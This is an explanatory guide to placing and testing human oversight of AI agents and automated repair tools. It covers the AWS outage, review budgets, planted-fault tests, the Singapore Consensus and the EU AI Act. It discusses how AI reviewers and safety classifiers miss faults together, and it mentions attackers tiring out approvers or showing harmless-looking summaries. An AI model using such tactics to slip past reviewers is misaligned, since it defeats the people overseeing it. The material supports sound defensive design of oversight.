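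Stopping automation also leaves its work undone. DynamoDB's DNS software maintained hundreds of thousands of records, adding capacity and directing traffic away from broken hardware. With the software off, AWS had to find another way to do the urgent parts of this work. Before a team relies on a stop control, it should know which tasks someone will have to take over and how soon.

A cancelled repair may also be half finished. When Ruth cancelled on Friday, the new servers were already sending payments. A better control would have listed what the tool had done and let her shut those servers down. Withdrawing the tool's credentials works even if the tool has stopped responding, but it can't recall a command that another system has already accepted.

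The control must also work during an outage. In October 2025, some customers couldn't sign in to the AWS console until 1:25 a.m. or create support cases until 2:40 a.m. An affected company that planned to log in and switch off a faulty tool, or to ask AWS for help, would have been unable to do either until then. The shop could keep a second way to stop its tool that doesn't depend on the same login or cloud region, and use it in drills.

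### Handing the incident to a person

Klein and colleagues also require agents to make their status and intentions obvious to teammates. This matters most when a tool stops without fixing the problem. AWS says its DevOps Agent lets a user escalate an investigation to AWS support staff with one click, which passes on the root cause analysis, measurements and repair plan. Azure SRE Agent logs each action with its time, trigger and result. Both features save people from having to reconstruct events during an incident.

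The tool's diagnosis may be wrong, so the person taking over needs to know what the tool did before hearing its diagnosis. For Friday's outage, a useful handover would state that the tool had started 200 extra workers, that they hadn't helped, how many were already sending payments, and whether the tool had further actions planned.

The handover should also settle who is in control. If Ruth starts to investigate while the tool is still making changes, she can't tell whether an improvement came from her action or the tool's. The simplest rule is that the tool stops making changes when a person takes over and resumes only when that person gives control back. It continues to collect data in the meantime.

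Deciding when the tool should call an engineer is harder. A tool that calls for every fault wakes people needlessly, while one that first tries five repairs over 40 minutes leaves the engineer with a worse outage and a more confusing history. Klein and colleagues' requirements include managing attention and controlling the time and effort spent on coordination. The shop could have its tool call Ruth after one failed repair, or as soon as it proposes something it has never done before. The second condition would have brought her in early on the most unusual outages, where she has the most to contribute.

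### When several tools repair the same system

Two tools can each work correctly and still cause harm together. Suppose one of the shop's tools adds workers whenever fewer than 20 are free, and another removes workers whenever the payment company is overloaded. In a slowdown like Friday's, they keep undoing each other's changes, and checkout stays unstable. An engineer who sees the number of workers rise and fall may spend half an hour looking for a fault in the servers.

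Something similar happened at AWS. From 7:04 in the morning, failed health checks caused software to shut down virtual machines that supported Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. This makes sense when replacements are easy to start, but EC2 was still having trouble launching them, so Lambda ran short of capacity. Redshift, a data analysis service, had automation that replaced machines whose credentials had expired. It took clusters out of use and then couldn't launch the replacements. Engineers stopped the backlog of replacements from growing at 6:45, but they didn't finish restoring the affected clusters until early the next day.

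Locks, which let only one tool change a resource at a time, can prevent direct collisions, but locking each step separately isn't enough for a repair with several steps. The DynamoDB Enactors already updated each name in a single protected operation, and the order of those operations caused the outage. A tool would need to hold the lock for the whole repair, or check before every step that the situation hasn't changed. The lock should also expire, because a crashed tool could otherwise prevent others from changing the resource.

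Klein and colleagues want team members to be able to predict each other's actions. A shared record of planned actions would help repair tools do this, because each tool could check whether another needs a machine before shutting it down. Before removing anything, each tool should also check that it has what it needs for the next step, such as room to launch a replacement.

At the shop, one tool protects checkout and the other protects the payment company. A lock doesn't set the priority between those goals, so a person has to decide in advance which tool gives way. AWS's engineers made a similar choice when Lambda was short of capacity, holding back background work to give priority to requests where someone was waiting for an answer. Until someone has decided for the shop, it is safer to let only one of the tools act and have the other call an engineer.

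## Choosing oversight points for a workflow and testing them

The shop doesn't have enough staff to check every point well, from the agent's first login to the repair of an outage. It has to choose which points people will check, then test whether those checks catch anything.

### A procedure for placing checks

A team can choose its oversight points in five steps:

1. List the outcomes that would do serious harm.
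2. For each one, find the last point at which someone can prevent or undo it.
3. Ask who could recognise the problem at that point, and what they would need to see.
4. Estimate how many requests would reach that person each day.
5. Spend the available time where a refusal prevents the most harm.

The table applies the first four steps to the checkout service, with illustrative numbers.

| Harmful outcome | Last point to prevent or undo it | Who could recognise it there | Requests a day |
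|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes live orders | Setting up the agent's login | Whoever chooses its permissions | Almost none |
| Customers' names leave the company | The prompt before the agent sends a file | Someone who knows what the file contains | 4 |
| Customers pay twice | Code review, since a rollback can't undo a charge | Someone who knows the payment code | 4 |
| Checkout stops in a slowdown | Widening the release, or switching off the retries | Someone who knows how many workers the shop has | 4 |
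| A repair makes an outage worse | Approving the repair | The on-call engineer, with payment traffic on screen | Less than one a week |

The check must happen by the last point, but an earlier point may be better. Ruth spotted the double charge in the plan, where correcting it took a few minutes. The shop still needs the code review, because the agent might write code that differs from the plan.

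The third step can also change who does a check. Ruth read the plan carefully but didn't know how many workers the shop had. Her colleague who manages the servers could have recognised the danger if the plan had stated how long a payment could occupy a worker.

For the last step, a team can compare points with a rough formula:

harm prevented per minute = chance a request is harmful × share of harmful requests the person catches × loss avoided / minutes per request.

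Suppose one command in 1,000 inside the agent's workspace is harmful and would cost $500 to fix. A reviewer who spends 18 seconds (0.3 minutes) on each approval prompt catches 14 percent of the harmful commands. This check prevents 0.001 × 0.14 × $500 / 0.3 = $0.23 of harm per minute of review. Now suppose one payment change in 20 has a fault that would cost $10,000, and a 30-minute review catches 60 percent of them. That review prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × $10,000 / 30 = $10 of harm per minute, more than 40 times as much.

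### The same four hours spent in two ways

Suppose the shop's engineers can spend four hours a day on checks. Each day, its agents make 200 requests to act and 15 changes, four of which are risky, meaning they affect payments, logins, stored data or shared time limits.

| Oversight point | Approval everywhere | Selected points |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' actions | 200 × 18 seconds = 60 min | 4 that reach outside the workspace × 5 min = 20 min |
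| Plans | 15 × 3 min = 45 min | 4 risky ones × 15 min = 60 min |
| Pull requests | 15 × 7 min = 105 min | 4 risky ones × 30 min = 120 min |
| Wider releases | 15 × 2 min = 30 min | 4 risky ones × 5 min = 20 min |
| Random sample of changes that skipped review | None | 1 × 20 min = 20 min |
| Total | 240 min | 240 min |

Fifteen minutes gives Ruth time to read the payment company's documentation and ask her colleague about the servers, while three minutes would let her do little more than read the plan.

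The difference is easiest to calculate for pull requests. In 50 working days, the shop has 200 risky changes and 550 others. If one in 20 is faulty, 10 of the risky changes and about 28 of the others have faults. A fault costs $10,000 in a risky change and $200 in any other. If the share of faults a reviewer catches also rises in proportion to reading time, reaching 60 percent at 30 minutes, a seven-minute review catches 14 percent.

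With approval everywhere, reviewers catch 1.4 of the risky faults and about four of the others, which saves about $15,000. With selected points, they catch six of the risky faults and save $60,000, not counting anything the random sample finds. The share of faults caught may not be proportional to reading time, since a quick look may catch the most obvious ones. But for approval everywhere to save as much as selected points, a seven-minute review would have to catch about 57 percent of faults, nearly as many as a 30-minute review.

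Selection depends on sorting the changes correctly. In this example, the shop would keep its advantage until it misfiled about three-quarters of its risky changes. However, those it misfiles may be the most dangerous, because a team is most likely to overlook a kind of harm it has never seen. The daily sample helps reveal such mistakes.

Repairs during an outage are too rare and urgent for a daily budget, so the shop has to separately weigh the harm that waiting for approval could cause.

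Once a team has chosen its oversight points, something other than the agent should enforce them. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a specification that lists an application's agents, tools, data and human checkpoints, and what the application may do. Separate software enforces the specification, so the limits don't depend on an agent following them voluntarily. The prototype demonstrates selected parts of the design but doesn't show that the design reduces harm. Keeping the checkpoints in one file could still help a team, because a reviewer can notice when someone proposes to remove a checkpoint.

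### The Singapore Consensus on intervention points

International guidance also favours human review at selected points. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) discuss this in a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They consider it impossible for people to approve each action as agents take on longer and more complex work, so they recommend human decisions at defined intervention points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. People can approve actions in advance, monitor them live, review them in batches or use AI to help with oversight.

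A framework by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries set by the user. At the shop, a change to payment code is high-stakes, an email to every customer is irreversible, and an agent suddenly opening 300 files is outlier behaviour. The five-step procedure starts from harms the team has already thought of, but unusual behaviour can reveal one the team missed, though it will often be harmless.

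Under the guidance, developers of agents should build ways for an agent to pause and request human input, and companies that deploy agents should choose the methods that suit their risks. When an agent passes work to other agents, whoever runs the coordinating software should maintain oversight across the whole chain.

A reviewer can have more options than approving or refusing an action. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the reviewer edit the action, so Ruth could correct the recipient of a file herself instead of refusing and waiting for another attempt. OpenAI's Operator agent requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks altogether.

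Bengio and colleagues also support graduated autonomy, in which a team relaxes approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. They base their advice on governance frameworks, research and developers' practices, but don't report testing which intervention points catch the most faults. A record of reliable work may also be weak evidence of how well a workflow would withstand attacks. They cite researchers at Google DeepMind who anticipate that attackers will tire out human approvers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

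### How checks combine

Many teams put two checks in a row, such as an AI reviewer and a person. If either can block a change, only the faults that both miss get through:

combined miss rate = miss rate of one check × share of its misses that the other check also misses.

If two checks each miss 30 percent of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9 percent. If they miss mostly the same faults, the combined miss rate approaches 30 percent.

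Most pairs of checks probably fall between these extremes. Suppose 20 of every 100 faults don't show in the diff, such as a conflict with the number of workers. Each check misses those 20 and 10 of the other 80, or 30 in total. If their misses among the 80 are independent, 20 + 80 × (10/80)² = 21.25 faults get past both checks. Adding a third check of the same kind would only reduce this to about 20, while giving one reviewer the worker settings could help much more.

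In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the testers and the classifier seem to have tended to miss the same commands. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's, and a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

A person who reads the AI reviewer's verdict first may miss the same faults the AI missed. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI reviewer flags 70 of 100 faulty changes and reports no problems in the other 30. A person who hadn't seen its verdict would catch 21 of those 30, leaving nine. After reading "no problems found", the same person looks less closely and catches only six, leaving 24. If this person also makes the final decision and wrongly dismisses seven of the 70 correct warnings, 31 faults get through in total, one more than if the AI reviewer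 blocked changes on its own.

The shop can reduce this effect by having the person record a decision before reading the AI reviewer's comments. An objection from either would then hold the change until someone resolved it. Letting either reviewer hold a change also increases false alarms. If each wrongly holds 10 percent of sound changes and their mistakes are independent, together they hold 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent.

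Two checks can also fail together because they depend on the same data or equipment. In My bad opinions, Hebert describes a possible common mode failure, in which one fault affects several teams' systems and all the teams' agents attempt repairs at once. At the shop, a monitoring failure could leave both the AI reviewer and the engineer without payment timings.

### Testing with planted faults

To learn what a check misses, a team can plant faults and count how many of them reviewers catch. Its policy should disclose this practice, because reviewers who discovered secret tests might stop trusting the team. It should not reveal the timing, because reviewers might then pay attention only during the test. The policy should also promise that nobody will be penalized for missing a planted fault. Otherwise, reviewers have a reason to protect themselves by rejecting anything unfamiliar.

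The planted faults must not be able to do harm. In a permission prompt, the organiser can change only the displayed text, as Anthropic did. In a pull request, a separate rule can block the merge until the organiser removes the fault.

Past incidents are a good source of realistic faults. The shop could plant code that creates a new reference number for each payment attempt, or a time limit that looks reasonable but holds a worker too long. If all the planted faults are obvious, the test will show only that people catch obvious faults.

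Planting too many faults would also distort the result. In the earlier example, the shop has about one real fault a week among 20 risky changes. Adding one planted fault a week would double the number of faults, but reviewers would still see mostly sound code. With one planted fault a day, about a quarter of the changes would be faulty, and reviewers might search harder than usual.

The shop should count a refusal as correct only if the reviewer identifies the planted fault. Someone who rejects the code because of an untidy variable name may approve it, with the fault still there, once the agent has changed the name. The shop should also have a second engineer examine some refusals of ordinary changes to estimate the false alarm rate.

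A very short decision time can show that a check couldn't have worked, since nobody can review 300 lines of payment code in 20 seconds. A long decision time is weaker evidence of a careful review, because the reviewer may have left the page open while away. The shop can also compare actual review times with the times it planned. If reviewers spend 10 minutes on changes that were supposed to get 30, either too many changes are reaching them or they consider the extra time unnecessary.

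The team also needs to follow approved changes after release, because planted faults cover only the mistakes someone thought to plant. When an approved change causes an outage, the team can check what the reviewer saw at each review point the change passed through. Some faults take months to appear, so an early count of outages will be too low.

As with rejected plans, it is hard to tell from approval rates alone whether reviewers catch harmful requests, especially when those requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of requests, and someone who clicks "approve" every time approves 100 percent.

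### How many planted faults are enough

A check that catches all 30 planted faults in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 10 percent. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n planted faults is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a 10 percent miss rate and 30 faults, that chance is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, so a perfect result is unlikely but possible.

Under the statistical rule of three, if a check has no misses in n tests, the upper limit for its miss rate is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. That is 10 percent for 30 tests and 3 percent for 100. If the check misses one of the 30, the upper limit rises to about 15 percent.

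At one planted fault a week, 30 tests take more than half a year. They are also too few to judge individual reviewers. If six people each catch all five of their planted faults, any one of them could still have a true miss rate as high as 45 percent. The shop could get results faster by asking reviewers to examine old changes with known faults. But the reviewers would know they were being tested, so the results would reflect how well they can review more than how well they usually do.

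The same tests can show how two checks combine. Suppose the shop plants 60 faults, and the AI reviewer and the person each miss 18. If their misses were independent, about five faults would get past both. If 15 get past both, the combined miss rate is 25 percent, and the shop should look for information that neither reviewer has.

The rule of three also applies to graduated autonomy. An agent that has completed 30 tasks without a serious mistake could still make one in every 10 tasks. That rate may be acceptable for edits to a help page but not for payment code. When the supplier updates the model, part of the old record may no longer apply.

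### Who learns and who fixes

After Friday's outage, the shop's records would show that Ruth had a button to stop the repair and pressed it with ten seconds left. A manager could blame her for reacting too slowly, which would make her what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone."

Hebert suggests tracking accountability by asking who has to learn and change how things are done after an incident. He expects that the person monitoring the AI tool will usually have to steer it better and fix it if possible, and that otherwise people will have to use it more judiciously. When engineers do all the learning and adjusting, he regards the AI as a tool that "cosplays as an independent agent".

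Ruth can learn to check payment traffic before accepting a diagnosis. But the supplier or administrator of the tool has to stop it from starting servers before its deadline, and a manager has to end the practice of making people account for lost sales when they cancel a repair. Whoever runs releases has to start measuring worker time per payment. If the outage review gives tasks only to Ruth, the next engineer on call will face most of the same problems.

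The person responsible for a check also needs the power to change it. If Ruth reports that two minutes is too short, someone has to extend the time or explain why the shop accepts the risk.

Laws can also rely too much on adding a person. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a "MABA-MABA trap" that policymakers fall into when they respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human to the decision. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Combining a person and an algorithm can create problems that neither has alone, so Crootof and colleagues argue that rules should govern the whole human-machine system. They draw lessons about technology, people and organisations from the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

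They also want policymakers to be clear about what the person is there to do. The roles they list include correcting errors, making a system more resilient, providing accountability and adding friction, and these can require different arrangements. A reviewer the shop wants to catch double charges needs payment knowledge and time. If the shop only wants to slow down the release of risky changes, a compulsory one-day delay would do that without a reviewer.

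Rules for a whole system are harder to enforce than a rule that a named person must approve each change, because an inspector can verify a signature in seconds but needs much longer to judge a reviewer's workload, information and authority. Test results could make system-wide rules easier to apply by letting an inspector ask for a measured miss rate along with the signature.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

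Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an example of what to avoid. Article 14 of the final Act still requires human oversight, but only for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override that output and stop the system.

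These requirements cover several of the conditions for a meaningful check. But Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate, and an override button helps only if the person recognises when to use it. Article 26 requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules without changing the article's wording. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready,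 so companies shouldn't plan on another extension.

A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterward. Suppliers update AI tools often, so a private company can't assume that a tool it bought in 2026 will remain outside the rules. Public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for the systems they use.

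### When an operations tool counts as a safety component

An AI tool for running software would most likely be high-risk if it were a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Under the 2026 regulation, a safety component is one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Tools used solely for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency or automation don't count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

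The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify an infrastructure tool as high risk only if it meets two conditions. The tool must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure to prevent physical harm to people or damage to property, and the company using it must be one that an EU country has formally identified as critical. Such companies can include providers of cloud computing, data centres, domain names and public communications networks.

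The first three rows below are the Commission's examples, and the last two apply its reasoning to other tools. Every row except the shop describes a company identified as critical.

| Tool and user | Safety component? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm control at a cloud computing centre | Yes | It protects people and the building |
| Trouble ticket management or network load prediction | No | It improves service and operations |
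| Detection of unauthorised access only | No | Its purpose is solely cybersecurity |
| The shop's AIOps tool | Almost certainly not | The shop doesn't provide critical infrastructure, and failed payments aren't physical harm |
| A repair agent at a cloud provider that hosts emergency calls | Uncertain | It keeps a service available, but its failure could endanger people |

The repair agent would probably fall outside the draft guidelines, because it protects the availability of a service rather than the physical infrastructure. But under the regulation, a company would have to consider whether a wrong repair could endanger people who need an ambulance. The Commission also considers whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

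The draft dates from May 2026, two months before the EU adopted the new definition, and the European Commission says it may update its examples. According to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The provider of the repair agent would therefore need legal advice on its case.

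A tool in one of the listed areas can still fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. By the Commission's reasoning, detecting duplicate alerts might qualify for this exemption, but ranking likely causes or recommending a repair would not, because those tasks influence the decision. The supplier makes this assessment itself, and must document it and register the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market.
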